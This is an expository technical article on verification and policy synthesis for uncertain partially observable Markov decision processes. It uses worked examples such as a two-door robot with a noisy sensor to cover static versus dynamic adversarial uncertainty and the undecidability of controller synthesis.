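# Verification and policy synthesis for uncertain partially observable Markov decision processes

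## Partially observable decision processes with uncertain probabilities

An uncertain partially observable Markov decision process (uncertain POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing the true state of its surroundings and knows the relevant probabilities only roughly. Robots and decision-support systems often face both difficulties. For example, a camera may sometimes misread a sign, and the engineer may not know exactly how often. Verification checks whether a given controller meets a requirement under every combination of probabilities the engineer considers possible. Synthesis computes a controller that passes this check. Names for the model vary because the literature spans artificial intelligence, operations research and formal methods (the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically). Many papers call it a robust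 POMDP, or an interval POMDP when each uncertain probability is given as a range with a lower and an upper bound.

### Deciding with and without sight of the state

The simplest model in this family, the Markov decision process (MDP), consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a transition function P and usually a reward function R. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the process moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. For any fixed s and a, these probabilities add up to one. R(s, a) is the payoff for taking a in s. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action. If every state offers only one action, the process is a Markov chain.

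A robot stands in front of two doors, exactly one of which is safe. The safe door is on the left or the right with probability 1/2 each. At every step the robot can look, which carries no penalty, or open a door, which ends the run in success or failure. If the robot could see which door is safe, this would be an MDP with a trivial solution, since opening that door always succeeds. But the robot can't, and each look gives a reading, "left" or "right", that is correct with probability 0.8.

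A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends an MDP with a finite set Z of observations and an observation function O, where O(s, z) is the probability that the agent receives observation z when the process is in state s. The agent chooses its actions based on its past observations and actions, without access to the state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) is the standard reference.

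Observation noise can be moved into the transition function by enlarging the state to include the latest reading. The robot's states then become pairs such as (safe door left, last reading "right"). Looking becomes a random transition between pairs, and the observation is the second element of the pair, so it is deterministic given the state. *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) rewrites its models this way so that all the imprecision is in the transition function and one kind of constraint handles it.

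What should the agent make of a string of noisy observations? It can keep a belief, that is, a probability distribution over the hidden states given the actions and observations so far. Suppose the belief is b, the agent takes action a and then receives z. Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

b′(t) = O(t, z) · Σₛ P(s, a, t) · b(s) / N

The sum is the predicted probability of being in state t after the action. The factor O(t, z) weights it by the probability of observing z in state t. N is the numerator summed over all t, so that the new belief adds up to one.

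The prediction step leaves the robot's belief unchanged because looking does not move the safe door. The belief that the left door is safe starts at 0.5. After one reading of "left" it is 0.8 · 0.5 / (0.8 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 0.5) = 0.8. A second "left" raises it to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), about 0.94, while a "right" would return it to 0.5. The belief depends only on the difference between the numbers of "left" and "right" readings, not on their order. More generally, a belief can summarize a history of any length without loss. Suilen (2026) uses this point in the seminar slides *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* to explain why a POMDP is essentially an ordinary decision process over histories.

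### Controllers and requirements

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In an MDP, for many common objectives, an optimal policy can choose actions deterministically from the current state alone. In a POMDP, a policy may depend on the entire history of observations and actions, and it may assign a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action. Such policies can be arbitrarily large. It is undecidable in general whether any policy meets a given threshold, even when the probabilities are known exactly.

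Practical methods therefore often use only finite-state controllers, which have a finite number of memory nodes and two functions. When the controller is in node n and the agent receives observation z, γ(n, z) picks the action a, possibly at random, and η(n, z, a) picks the next node. A controller with a single node is memoryless, so its choice of action depends only on the latest observation.

A controller with four nodes can open the door favoured by the majority of three looks. In the start node it looks, and when the first reading arrives it looks again and moves to a node that records that reading as "left" or "right". If the second reading agrees with the first, it opens the door they favour, because a third look could not overturn the majority. If the second reading disagrees, it looks once more and moves to a fourth node, which represents a tie, where it opens whichever door the third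 reading favours.

Pairing every state of the POMDP with every memory node gives a larger model, called the product. If the controller is fixed, the product has no choices left and is an ordinary Markov chain, so standard methods can compute its success probability. If only the number of nodes is fixed, finding the best controller of that size is equivalent to finding the best memoryless policy on the product. Cubuktepe and colleagues rely on this equivalence, so their method only has to handle memoryless policies, because the product already includes the memory.

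The requirement, usually called a specification, sets a threshold. The two common kinds are reachability specifications, which require the probability of eventually reaching a set T of target states to be at least λ, and expected reward or cost specifications, which require the expected total collected on the way to a goal to be at least, or at most, some κ. For the robot, T contains the states in which it has opened the safe door, and λ is 0.75. This specification is written P≥0.75(◇T), where ◇ means "eventually".

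Engineers often want a robot to do more than reach a target. It may have to visit one place before another, or never enter a third. Temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements on the order of events. *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization* (Suilen, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) does not treat temporal logic in detail, on the grounds that its constraints reduce to reachability.

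The reduction uses an automaton, a small machine that follows the run and changes state according to what happens. For example, an automaton with four states (no look yet, one look, two or more looks, rule broken) can track the rule "open the safe door, but open nothing before looking twice". The product model pairs each state of the POMDP with a state of the automaton, and the two change together. The rule then becomes a reachability objective of getting to a pair in which the safe door is open and the automaton is not in "rule broken". Requirements about endless behaviour, such as returning to a charger again and again, take one more step, which is to find the parts of the product where a run can remain and fulfil the requirement forever, and make those the target. The product is larger than the original model, but it lets an algorithm for reachability handle all these requirements.

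### Intervals in place of numbers

So far we have assumed that the figure 0.8 is right. An uncertain POMDP does not need this assumption. As Cubuktepe and colleagues define it, the states, actions, observations and rewards are the same as in an ordinary POMDP, but each transition or observation probability is an interval with a lower and an upper bound. If the two bounds are equal, the probability is a single number and is called nominal. A model with only nominal probabilities is an ordinary POMDP.

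The uncertainty set contains all the transition and observation probabilities that the intervals allow. Each member takes one value from every interval so that the transition probabilities for each state and action sum to one, as do the observation probabilities. The result is an ordinary POMDP, called an instantiation of the uncertain one. The robot's sensor reads correctly with probability q_L when the left door is safe and q_R when the right door is safe. Both probabilities are unknown but lie in [0.7, 0.9], so the probability of a wrong reading lies in [0.1, 0.3]. Since q_L and q_R can take any values in their interval, there are uncountably many instantiations. The nominal model has q_L = q_R = 0.8. Another instantiation has q_L = 0.7 and q_R = 0.9, which might describe a sensor disturbed by glare from a window on the left.

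A policy robustly satisfies a specification if it meets the threshold in every instantiation.

The uncertain probabilities can be treated as the choices of an adversary, conventionally called "nature", who picks them to make the agent do as badly as possible. A policy that performs well against nature performs well under every admissible model. Krale, Bovy and colleagues describe the model as a two-player game of this kind in *On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs* (2025). Bovy, Suilen and colleagues proved in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) that the best achievable value can depend on whether nature must fix its probabilities once (static uncertainty) or may choose them afresh at every step (dynamic uncertainty).

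Both groups that optimise over such models require each interval either to have a lower bound above zero or to be exactly zero at both ends. Otherwise, nature could delete a transition and so change which states the agent can reach. Suilen and colleagues remark that allowing a lower bound of zero with a positive upper bound would give a different and theoretically harder problem. The robot's intervals start at 0.7 and 0.1, so they meet the condition.

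The intervals often come from limited data. If a technician tests the sensor 64 times and about 80% of the readings are correct, the standard error is 0.05, and the usual interval of two standard errors either way runs from 0.7 to 0.9. Such an interval misses the true value about one time in twenty, and any guarantee based on it carries that risk. Any method that estimates transition probabilities by sampling has the same problem, including reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the fully observable case, gives this problem as a main reason to work with sets of probabilities.

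Manufacturers' tolerances are another source of uncertainty, since a data sheet may give only a range for a device's accuracy. The aircraft collision-avoidance system in an example by Suilen, Jansen and colleagues has both kinds of uncertainty. It advises pilots whose reaction times can be estimated only from unreliable data, and it receives false readings of other aircraft's speed and altitude at a rate that is not known exactly.

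People are another source of uncertainty in the probabilities. Osogami (2015), in *Robust partially observable Markov decision process*, notes that experts often set POMDP parameters by hand, in applications such as spoken dialogue systems and assistance for people who need help with daily tasks. If one expert puts the sensor's accuracy at 0.7 and another at 0.9, the interval between them preserves their disagreement, which an average would hide. Cubuktepe and colleagues make a similar case with a system that advises a spacecraft operator on changing orbit. Existing models use a single probability for the operator's responsiveness, but several operators work the console, and one value may not fit them all.

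An interval gives the range of a parameter's possible values without indicating which are more likely, whereas the Bayesian treatment puts a probability distribution over the unknown parameters and maximises the average outcome. Suppose an engineer assumes that the sensor's accuracy is uniformly distributed over [0.7, 0.9]. A single observation is then correct with probability 0.8 on average, but this average does not show how poor the sensor could be. Maximising the average may be right for a fleet of many robots with different sensors, where the average outcome is what matters, but it is less suitable for a single robot whose sensor happens to be poor.

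The uncertainty also affects the belief. After one reading of "left", Bayes' rule gives a belief of 0.7 in the left door under the worst sensor and 0.9 under the best. The robot cannot tell which instantiation it is in, so it has a range of beliefs instead of one.

### One look or three

The first controller looks once and opens the door the reading indicates, so it succeeds with probability ½·q_L + ½·q_R. This is 0.8 in the nominal model, above the required 0.75, but only 0.7 in the worst instantiation, where both accuracies are 0.7. If the accuracy is the same for both doors, the controller misses the requirement for any value below 0.75, and those values make up a quarter of the interval. A proof that covers only the nominal model would therefore be correct, but the real robot might still miss the requirement.

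A second look does not improve the robot's chance of success. If the two readings agree, the robot opens the door they indicate, and if they disagree, it has to guess. With accuracy q, it succeeds with probability q² + ½ · 2q(1 − q) = q, the same as after one look.

The third look makes the difference. The majority of three readings is correct if all three are correct or exactly two are, which has probability

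m(q) = q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 3q² − 2q³.

This function increases with q over the whole interval, so the worst case is again q = 0.7 for both doors, where the value is 3 · 0.49 − 2 · 0.343 = 0.784. The majority controller therefore meets the threshold of 0.75 under every admissible sensor.

| Success probability | Accuracy 0.7 (worst) | Accuracy 0.8 (nominal) | Accuracy 0.9 (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
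| Majority of three looks | 0.784 | 0.896 | 0.972 |

The one-look controller needs no memory. It looks when it has no reading, and opens the indicated door when it has one. Majority voting does need memory, and no memoryless controller can pass as majority voting does, even though the robot can look as often as it likes without penalty. A memoryless controller forgets every reading but the last, so it can only decide at random, after each reading, whether to open a door or look again.

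If a memoryless controller is equally likely to act on "left" and on "right", the reading it acts on is correct with probability q, just as if it had looked once. If it is more likely to act on one of them, its success probability rises for one door and falls by more for the other. For example, with q = 0.7 and a controller twice as likely to act on "left", it succeeds with probability about 0.82 when the left door is safe and 0.54 when the right one is, which averages 0.68. Opening the door that the reading indicates is unsafe only lowers the success probability. Memoryless controllers can therefore reach at most 0.7 under the worst sensor, whereas under the nominal sensor one reaches 0.8 and satisfies the specification. The task and the threshold are the same in both cases, so the need for memory comes from the interval.

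The robot gains this robustness without using more time or fuel, because looking uses neither. If each look used time or fuel, the three-look controller would use more than the one-look controller in every instantiation, including those where one look would have been enough.

### Where the model came from

Interval models were applied to fully observable MDPs before they were applied to POMDPs. Givan, Leach and Dean (1997), in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, a technical report from Brown University, defined a set of ordinary MDPs through upper and lower bounds on the transition probabilities and rewards. One motive was to shrink large models by lumping similar states together, with intervals covering the differing transition probabilities of the states in each lump. The journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), gave an algorithm for robust verification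 under full observability, which takes a fixed policy and computes, for each state, the tightest range that covers the policy's value in every MDP of the set. Formal methods researchers started in parallel from interval Markov chains, and Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) later extended interval MDPs from rewards to the probability of reaching a set of states.

The extension to hidden states is harder to date. Later papers on uncertain POMDPs regularly cite *Sampling-Based Motion Planning With Sensing Uncertainty* (Burns and Brock, 2007) as an early example, but the connection is loose. It presents a motion planner for robots with an unreliable map of their workspace. The planner looks for paths with little uncertainty and calls for more sensing where needed. A related technical report, *Sampling-Based Motion Planning Using Uncertain Knowledge* (Burns and Brock, 2006), labels each stretch of a possible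 path with a single probability that something blocks it. This corresponds to a noisy sensor with known error rates, which is closer to an ordinary POMDP than to one with probability intervals.

Also in 2007, Itoh and Nakamura's *Partially observable Markov decision processes with imprecise parameters* introduced intervals for both transition and observation probabilities, but it counted a policy as optimal if it maximises the expected reward for at least one way of weighting the possible parameter values. Itoh and Nakamura used the freedom to choose that weighting to reduce the computation. A policy that is best for the nominal sensor meets this criterion regardless of how it performs at 0.7. According to Osogami, Ni and Liu's 2012 work computed policies for the best case, the opposite of the robust approach.

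Osogami was the first to ask for the policy that is best in the worst case, and presents the 2015 paper as the start of the study of robust POMDPs. Suilen's timeline of the field also begins with it. The paper's test problem, an old benchmark called Heaven and Hell, resembles the two doors. One of two exits is heaven and the other is hell. The agent is penalized for every step, but it can make a detour to a sign that shows which exit is which and is sometimes wrong. If the error rate is high, the detour is not worth the extra steps and the agent should pick an exit blindly. Osogami allowed the error rate to deviate from its nominal value of 0.1, so the planner has to decide whether to visit the sign without knowing exactly how reliable it is.

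## What the adversary that picks the probabilities may do

The worst case depends on the intervals, whether the uncertainty is static or dynamic, what nature observes, and whether nature moves before or after the agent. The same controller can therefore have different guarantees under the same intervals.

### A coin that may change

A coin lands heads with probability p, and the agent knows only that p lies in [0.1, 0.9]. The agent sees one toss and bets that the next toss will match it. If nature must pick one p for both tosses, the bet wins with probability p² + (1 − p)², because the tosses match when both are heads or both are tails. The minimum is 0.5, at p = 0.5. Any bias helps the agent, because the first toss is evidence of which side the coin favors.

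If nature may choose p again after seeing the first toss, it picks p = 0.1 after heads and p = 0.9 after tails, and the bet wins with probability 0.1. If it may change p but cannot see the first toss, its best plan is 0.9 for one toss and 0.1 for the other, and the bet wins with probability 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.18.

Letting the coin change between tosses lowers the value of the matching bet from 0.5 to 0.1, but the optimal value in this game stays at 0.5. An agent that ignores the first toss and bets at random wins with probability 0.5 whether or not the coin changes, provided that nature does not see the bet before the second toss. No policy can guarantee more, because nature can always pick p = 0.5.

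### Which choices restrict each other

An uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular, or simply rectangular, if nature's choice for one state-action pair does not restrict its choice for any other pair. Formally, the set is a product of smaller sets, one for each pair (s, a). Interval models have this property, since the requirement that probabilities add up to one applies to each pair separately. In an s-rectangular set, the choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other, but choices in different states may not.

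The two-door robot's accuracies q_L and q_R vary independently. If the engineer knows that the sensor has the same accuracy for both doors, the constraint q_L = q_R links two states and the uncertainty set is no longer rectangular. Dropping the constraint enlarges the set, so a guarantee for the larger set also holds for the smaller one, though it may be pessimistic. Here, dropping it doesn't change the majority controller's guarantee, because the controller's worst case has both accuracies at 0.7.

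Enlarging the state to include the latest observation can also break the link between probabilities that should be equal, and this can go unnoticed. In the coin game, the enlarged model has separate states for "last toss heads" and "last toss tails", but the coin is the same, so the same p should apply in both. If a modeller gives each state its own interval, nature can assign 0.1 to one and 0.9 to the other before the run starts. The matching bet then wins with probability 0.1, even though nature keeps both values fixed during the run.

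### Why sight of the state removes the difference

Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2005) introduced the distinction between static and dynamic uncertainty for fully observable models. For rectangular robust MDPs with a finite horizon or discounted reward, Iyengar proved that both give the same value. (Discounting multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ for some γ below one, so later rewards count for less.)

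The equivalence holds because an agent who sees the state needs no memory in such a model. Each time the run returns to a state, the agent behaves as it did before, so nature faces the same problem and its earlier choice of probabilities is still its best. Memory would not help the agent against a static nature either, because once nature has committed to its worst probabilities, the agent faces an ordinary MDP, where a memoryless policy is optimal. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes Iyengar's lemma but notes that the equivalence does not extend to nonstationary policies, which may act differently in the same state at different times.

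Under partial observability, the agent generally needs memory, so the argument fails. Bovy and colleagues prove this with a small rectangular model in which the optimal values differ.

The run begins with a fair random choice between two signals, light and dark. After light, the run moves to hidden state X with probability 0.9 and to hidden state Y with probability 0.1. After dark, it always moves to Y. The agent cannot tell X from Y, and it must choose action a or b.

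In X, with probability p, action a earns 200 and b earns 0; otherwise a earns 0 and b earns 100. In Y, with probability q, action a earns 0 and b earns 200; otherwise a earns 100 and b earns 0. Nature picks p and q from [0.1, 0.9], and the agent does not see which rewards apply. The uncertainty set is rectangular because p affects only X and q affects only Y.

Let x be the probability that the agent plays a after light, and y the probability that it plays a after dark. Write q₁ for nature's choice of q after light and q₂ for its choice after dark. Adding up all the ways to earn a reward gives

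V = 45 − 40x + (135x − 45)p + (10 − 15x)q₁ + 50y + (100 − 150y)q₂.

Static uncertainty forces q₁ = q₂, while dynamic uncertainty lets them differ. If the agent sets x = 1/3, the term with p vanishes. If it also sets y = 0.7, what remains is

V = 66⅔ + 5q₁ − 5q₂.

Against a static nature, the last two terms cancel, so the agent earns 66⅔ whatever nature does. It cannot guarantee more, because every policy earns 66⅔ when p = q = 1/3. A dynamic nature remembers the signal, sets q₁ = 0.1 and q₂ = 0.9, and lowers the same policy's value to 62⅔. The agent does best by changing y to 2/3, which removes q₂ from the formula and leaves 65 + 5q₁. Nature then sets q₁ = 0.1, so the optimal value is 65½.

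| Agent's policy | Guaranteed reward, static | Guaranteed reward, dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1/3, y = 0.7 | 66⅔ | 62⅔ |
| x = 1/3, y = 2/3 | 65½ | 65½ |

Memory causes the gap because the agent behaves differently in Y depending on the signal it saw earlier. Nature therefore does best with one value of q after light and another after dark, and only dynamic uncertainty allows both. If the agent could see Y, it could ignore how it got there, and a single value of q would be best for nature.

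Nature needs memory as well for static and dynamic uncertainty to differ. The survey by Suilen and colleagues cites a result that, for discounted rewards, the two still coincide in rectangular robust POMDPs if nature must play without memory. In the example above, a nature that forgot the signal would have to use the same q on both branches.

The same effect appears when the agent uses a finite-state controller. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) examines how far observation probabilities may deviate from their nominal values for a given controller. The admissible deviation can be smaller under dynamic uncertainty than under static uncertainty, but never larger, because nature can then choose the probabilities based on the controller's current memory node as well as the state and action.

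### Between fixed and free

Bovy and colleagues call the moment at which nature's choices become permanent "stickiness". Stickiness is full under static uncertainty, where every choice is permanent from the start, and zero under dynamic uncertainty, where choices never become permanent. Partial forms lie between these extremes. A function with values 0 and 1 specifies whether each uncertain parameter's current value becomes permanent, based on what nature observes and the agent's latest action.

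Their example is a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with a probability that the operator doesn't know but that stays the same throughout the flight, so full stickiness fits. Wind also pushes the drone off course, but it changes during the flight, so zero stickiness fits. For the partial case, they imagine a municipality installing monitors in no-fly zones. The probability of detection can change while the municipality tries out different positions, but it stays fixed once the monitors are in place.

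One partial form of stickiness fixes a parameter as soon as it might have influenced a transition, given the latest observation and action. Bovy and colleagues tested it on an extended version of the light-and-dark model, in which p and q are used a second time. The optimal value is about 74.0 with full stickiness, 71.9 with this intermediate form and about 70.8 with zero stickiness. Assuming full or zero stickiness for a system that lies in between may therefore give a value that is too high or too low.

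### Who moves first

Another rule determines whether nature sees the agent's latest action before picking the probabilities. For example, suppose a model has one decision, where action a gives a reward of 300 with probability p and action b gives the same reward with probability 1 − p, with p again in [0.1, 0.9].

If the agent moves first, nature sees the action and makes it fail as often as possible, with p = 0.1 after a and p = 0.9 after b. The agent earns 30 on average whatever it does. If nature moves first, it must commit to a single p without knowing the action, and the agent doesn't see p either. Nature's best choice is p = 0.5, the agent can choose its action at random, and the value is 150.

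This example from Bovy and colleagues is fully observable, so the order of play can matter even without hidden states. The effect depends on the two actions sharing one p. Under dynamic uncertainty with an (s, a)-rectangular set, the order makes no difference, because nature can choose a separate response to each action in advance. Under static uncertainty, the order can matter even when nature's choices for different actions are independent, because if nature moves second, it sees the agent's first action before fixing all the other probabilities. Bovy and colleagues give an example of this with full stickiness.

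### Deleting a transition

Interval models usually exclude lower bounds of zero when the upper bound is positive, because otherwise a tiny change in the interval can move a guaranteed probability from one to zero. Suppose a robot tries to climb a kerb, and each attempt succeeds with a probability between ε and 0.5. If ε is positive, however small, a robot that keeps trying eventually gets over the kerb with probability one. If ε is zero, nature picks zero and the robot never gets over.

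With a limit of n attempts, the worst-case probability of success is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls smoothly to zero as ε does. Discounted rewards also change smoothly with ε. The jump arises with objectives that have no time limit, such as eventually reaching a target.

An uncertainty set is graph-preserving if every transition that has probability zero in one instantiation has probability zero in all of them. The survey by Suilen and colleagues explains that many algorithms first use the graph to find which states can reach the target with certainty, and that this analysis holds for the whole set only if the graph is the same in every instantiation. For interval MDPs, the survey also cites work that does not require graph preservation and uses statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities by simulation.

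Under this condition, a modeller may have to decide whether a failure is impossible or just rare. If 64 attempts produce no failure, the data are compatible with a failure probability of either zero or 1%. The condition doesn't allow an interval that starts at zero and covers both cases.

### The game written out

Bovy and colleagues turn all these rules into a partially observable stochastic game, a game in which two players take turns, chance affects the outcome and neither player need see the full state. A state of the game records the state of the robust POMDP together with every parameter value that has become permanent. When the agent moves first, a round has these steps:

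1. The agent and nature receive their observations. Some are public, and others are private to one player.
2. The agent chooses an action, and nature sees it.
3. Nature chooses values for the parameters that agree with those already permanent.
4. Chance selects the next state from the resulting probabilities, and the record of permanent values grows if any new ones stick.

Every policy in the robust POMDP corresponds to exactly one policy in the game, and the two earn the same reward. With zero stickiness, the game has finitely many states because they don't have to record nature's past choices. With full stickiness, it has infinitely many because each of nature's infinitely many possible first choices leads to different states.

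For a finite horizon, Bovy and colleagues prove that the game always has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies such that neither player can gain by changing only its own. Standard existence theorems do not apply directly because nature has infinitely many choices. They therefore recast the game so that its state summarises possible histories and nature's policy, then show that the result is a convex game of a type for which a 1986 theorem guarantees an equilibrium.

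The agent therefore has a policy that attains the best guaranteed value, and announcing that policy beforehand would not lower this value. The theorem holds without rectangularity. Bovy and colleagues left open whether the theorem extends to discounted rewards over an infinite horizon.

*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) develops the dynamic version for rectangular sets in which the allowed distributions for each state and action form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Intervals give sets of this kind. Any distribution in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, so nature can reproduce it by choosing a corner at random with those weights, and needs only finitely many moves.

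They translate such models into partially observable stochastic games and back again. The translation preserves the probability distribution of the reward, up to a constant scaling factor, so it also covers objectives that penalise risk as well as low average reward. Hardness results for these games therefore carry over to robust POMDPs.

### Choosing the rules

Earlier papers on robust POMDPs rarely stated their rules for nature, so Bovy and colleagues classified them later. Osogami, El Chamie and Mostafa (2018), Saghafian (2018), and Nakao, Jiang and Shen (2021) all use dynamic uncertainty with the agent moving first. Suilen, Jansen and colleagues, and Cubuktepe and colleagues, use static uncertainty with nature moving first. Saghafian's problem statement describes a single unknown model that stays fixed, but the paper's algorithm solves the dynamic version. Values from the two groups are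 not directly comparable, even on the same benchmark with the same intervals.

The choice of version should depend on the source of the uncertainty. A miscalibrated sensor has the same error rates all day, which suggests static uncertainty, whereas changing weather suggests dynamic uncertainty. If the environment can react to the agent's action, as a pursuer or a nearby driver can, nature should pick the probabilities after seeing that action.

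If the engineer is unsure whether nature is static or dynamic, a dynamic guarantee is the cautious choice. A dynamic nature can always repeat its first choice, so it can do everything a static nature can, and a controller that passes against it also passes in the static case. A controller that passes in the static case can still fail against a dynamic nature, as the policy that drops from 66⅔ to 62⅔ shows.

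Letting the adversary change the probabilities over time lowers the optimal value by less than 2% in the light-and-dark model, but it cuts the guarantee for the matching bet on the coin from 0.5 to 0.1. An engineer who rejected that bet because of the 0.1 figure would be guarding against a coin whose bias changes between tosses, which does not happen with a real coin.

The two-door robot's guarantee of 0.784 holds whether the sensor's accuracy stays the same or changes from one look to the next. A wrong reading never helps the majority controller, so nature's best choice at every look is the lowest accuracy, 0.7, whatever the earlier readings were.

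## Which questions are undecidable and which are only hard

Majority voting guarantees the two-door robot a success probability of 0.784. If the engineer raises the requirement to 0.9, majority voting fails, but some other controller may pass. No algorithm can decide in finitely many steps, for every uncertain POMDP and every threshold, whether some controller meets the threshold. The question is therefore undecidable, even when every probability is known exactly. Restricted versions can be decided, but the algorithms can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the model.

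### A blind agent reads out a word

Suppose a POMDP shows the same observation in every state. The agent learns nothing during the run, so a deterministic policy is a list of actions fixed in advance. Suppose also that one action, "stop", leads to the target from some states and to a dead end from all others. Then only the finite list of actions before the first "stop" matters.

This model is a probabilistic finite automaton under another name. Such an automaton reads a word letter by letter and moves at random between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the letter. It accepts a word with the probability that it is in an accepting state after the last letter. The agent's actions are the letters, its plans are the words, and the accepting states are those from which "stop" leads to the target. A plan of m actions succeeds with a probability above λ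 if

πᵀM₁M₂…M_m f > λ,

where π is the starting distribution, Mᵢ is the matrix of transition probabilities for the i-th action, and f has a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for every other state.

Randomising does not help the agent. A randomised policy is a mixture of words, so its success probability is an average of theirs. If that average exceeds λ, at least one word also has a success probability above λ.

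The emptiness problem is to decide whether a probabilistic finite automaton accepts any word with a probability above λ. This problem is undecidable, and *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) uses that result to show that probabilistic planning is undecidable too. The paper then extends the result to POMDPs with discounted, undiscounted or average rewards and to the task of avoiding bad states. According to *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024), Nasu and Honda first proved the automata result in 1969, although most later papers credit a 1971 book by Paz that reproduced their proof. Condon and Lipton found an independent proof in 1989 that is easier to follow.

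### Comparing two long blocks with coins

Condon and Lipton's proof starts from a machine with finitely many control states and two counters. At every step, the machine tests which counters are zero, changes each counter by at most one and moves to a new control state. These machines can compute anything a computer can, so no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it halts when started with both counters at zero. The proof turns each machine into an automaton that accepts some word with high probability if and only if the machine halts.

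A halting run can be written as a word. For each step, the word has as many 0s as the value of the first counter, then as many 1s as the value of the second, then a letter for the control state. An ordinary automaton can check the word's format, its start and end, and the changes of control state. It cannot check that the counters are updated correctly, for example that one block of 0s is exactly one longer than the block before, because the blocks can be arbitrarily long and its memory is finite.

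The automaton uses coin flips to make up for its limited memory when testing whether a block of i letters and a block of j letters have the same length. It flips a red coin twice for each letter of the first block, an orange coin twice for each letter of the second, and a blue coin and a green coin once each for every letter of either block. For each coin, it records only whether tails has come up.

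The automaton also tracks i − j modulo 12 and outputs "different" if it is not zero. Otherwise, it outputs "different" if red or orange has shown only heads while blue and green have both shown tails. In the reverse case, it outputs "same". In all other cases, by far the most common for long blocks, it outputs "undecided".

If i = j, all four coins make the same number of flips, so "same" and "different" are equally likely. If i = 10 and j = 22, the red coin makes 20 flips and shows only heads with probability 2⁻²⁰. The blue and green coins make 32 flips each, so the probability that at least one of them shows only heads is at most 2 · 2⁻³² = 2⁻³¹. "Different" is therefore at least 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as likely as "same". The same bound holds for any two unequal lengths that pass the modulo test, because they differ by at least 12.

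The automaton makes one such comparison for each pair of successive counter values. Its verdict on the run is "correct" if all comparisons output "same" and "incorrect" if all output "different". Otherwise it gives no verdict. For a genuine halting run, the two verdicts are equally likely. If the run contains a counter error, at least one comparison is 2,048 times as likely to output "different" as "same", and none is more likely to output "same", so "incorrect" is at least 2,048 times as likely as "correct".

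Verdicts are extremely rare, so the input word repeats the run many times. The automaton accepts at the first "correct" and rejects after ten "incorrect" verdicts or when the input ends. If the machine halts, ten "incorrect" verdicts precede the first "correct" with probability of only about 1/1,024, and with enough copies the automaton accepts with probability above 0.99. If the machine never halts, every run in the input contains an error, and the automaton rejects every word with probability at least 0.99. An algorithm for the emptiness problem would therefore decide whether the machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

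### How far the barrier reaches

Because of the gap between 0.99 and 0.01, approximating the best acceptance probability is undecidable too. Changing the constants in Rote's proof makes this probability either larger than 1 − ε or smaller than ε, for any ε > 0. No algorithm can therefore tell in general whether the best success probability of a POMDP is close to one or close to zero.

Even small models can have undecidable problems. Rote gives a single automaton with 11 states and 53 letters for which emptiness is undecidable even though only the starting distribution varies. In the corresponding POMDP, the transition probabilities are fixed and only the agent's initial belief changes. In a later paper, Rote needs only six states if each state can output a rational number instead of a yes or no.

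The words in the proof are very long, however. By Rote's estimate, a halting run of m steps needs about 5 · 4^(m²) copies, which is about 5.6 · 10¹⁵ for five steps. No robot will carry out a plan that long. Limiting the length of the run restores decidability.

Any question that is undecidable for POMDPs is also undecidable for uncertain POMDPs, because every POMDP is an uncertain POMDP whose probability intervals are single points. Nature then has nothing to choose, so this holds whether the uncertainty is static or dynamic.

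Undecidability affects only the case where no plan exists. As Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a search can be guaranteed to find a plan eventually if there is one, but it may run forever if there is none.

For uncertain POMDPs with closed intervals and a strict reachability threshold λ, a search through ever larger finite-state controllers eventually finds one that succeeds with probability above λ against every strategy of nature, if any policy does. Such a policy must exceed λ within some finite number of steps against each strategy. Because the intervals are closed, a compactness argument gives one number of steps that works against all strategies. A finite-state controller can imitate the policy for that many steps, so it also exceeds λ, and the search eventually reaches a controller that does.

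Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for safety in ordinary POMDPs in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*. Let W be the set of beliefs from which the agent can avoid bad states forever with probability one. Under any policy, a run has probability zero of avoiding both W and bad states forever. A policy that stays safe with probability above α therefore reaches W within some finite number of steps with probability above α. A finite-state controller can copy the policy for those steps and, on reaching W, switch to a finite-memory policy that keeps the agent safe.

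### A best value that no controller attains

For the two doors, the question about 0.9 has an easy answer. The robot can keep looking until one side leads by k readings and then open that door. If the sensor has accuracy 0.7 for both doors, a string of readings in which "left" leads by k contains n + k readings of "left" and n of "right", for some n. Its probability is 0.7ⁿ⁺ᵏ · 0.3ⁿ if the left door is safe and 0.3ⁿ⁺ᵏ · 0.7ⁿ if the right one is. The ratio does not depend on n, so the robot opens the safe door with probability

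0.7ᵏ / (0.7ᵏ + 0.3ᵏ).

This is also the worst case over the whole interval, because a wrong reading never helps the robot.

| Required lead | Memory nodes | Worst-case success | Average number of looks at accuracy 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.700 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.845 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.927 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 11 | 0.994 | 14.8 |

A lead of three therefore meets the threshold of 0.9. A lead of two beats majority voting and uses one fewer memory node, because after a tie the robot starts again instead of acting on the next reading. However, the number of looks is no longer limited.

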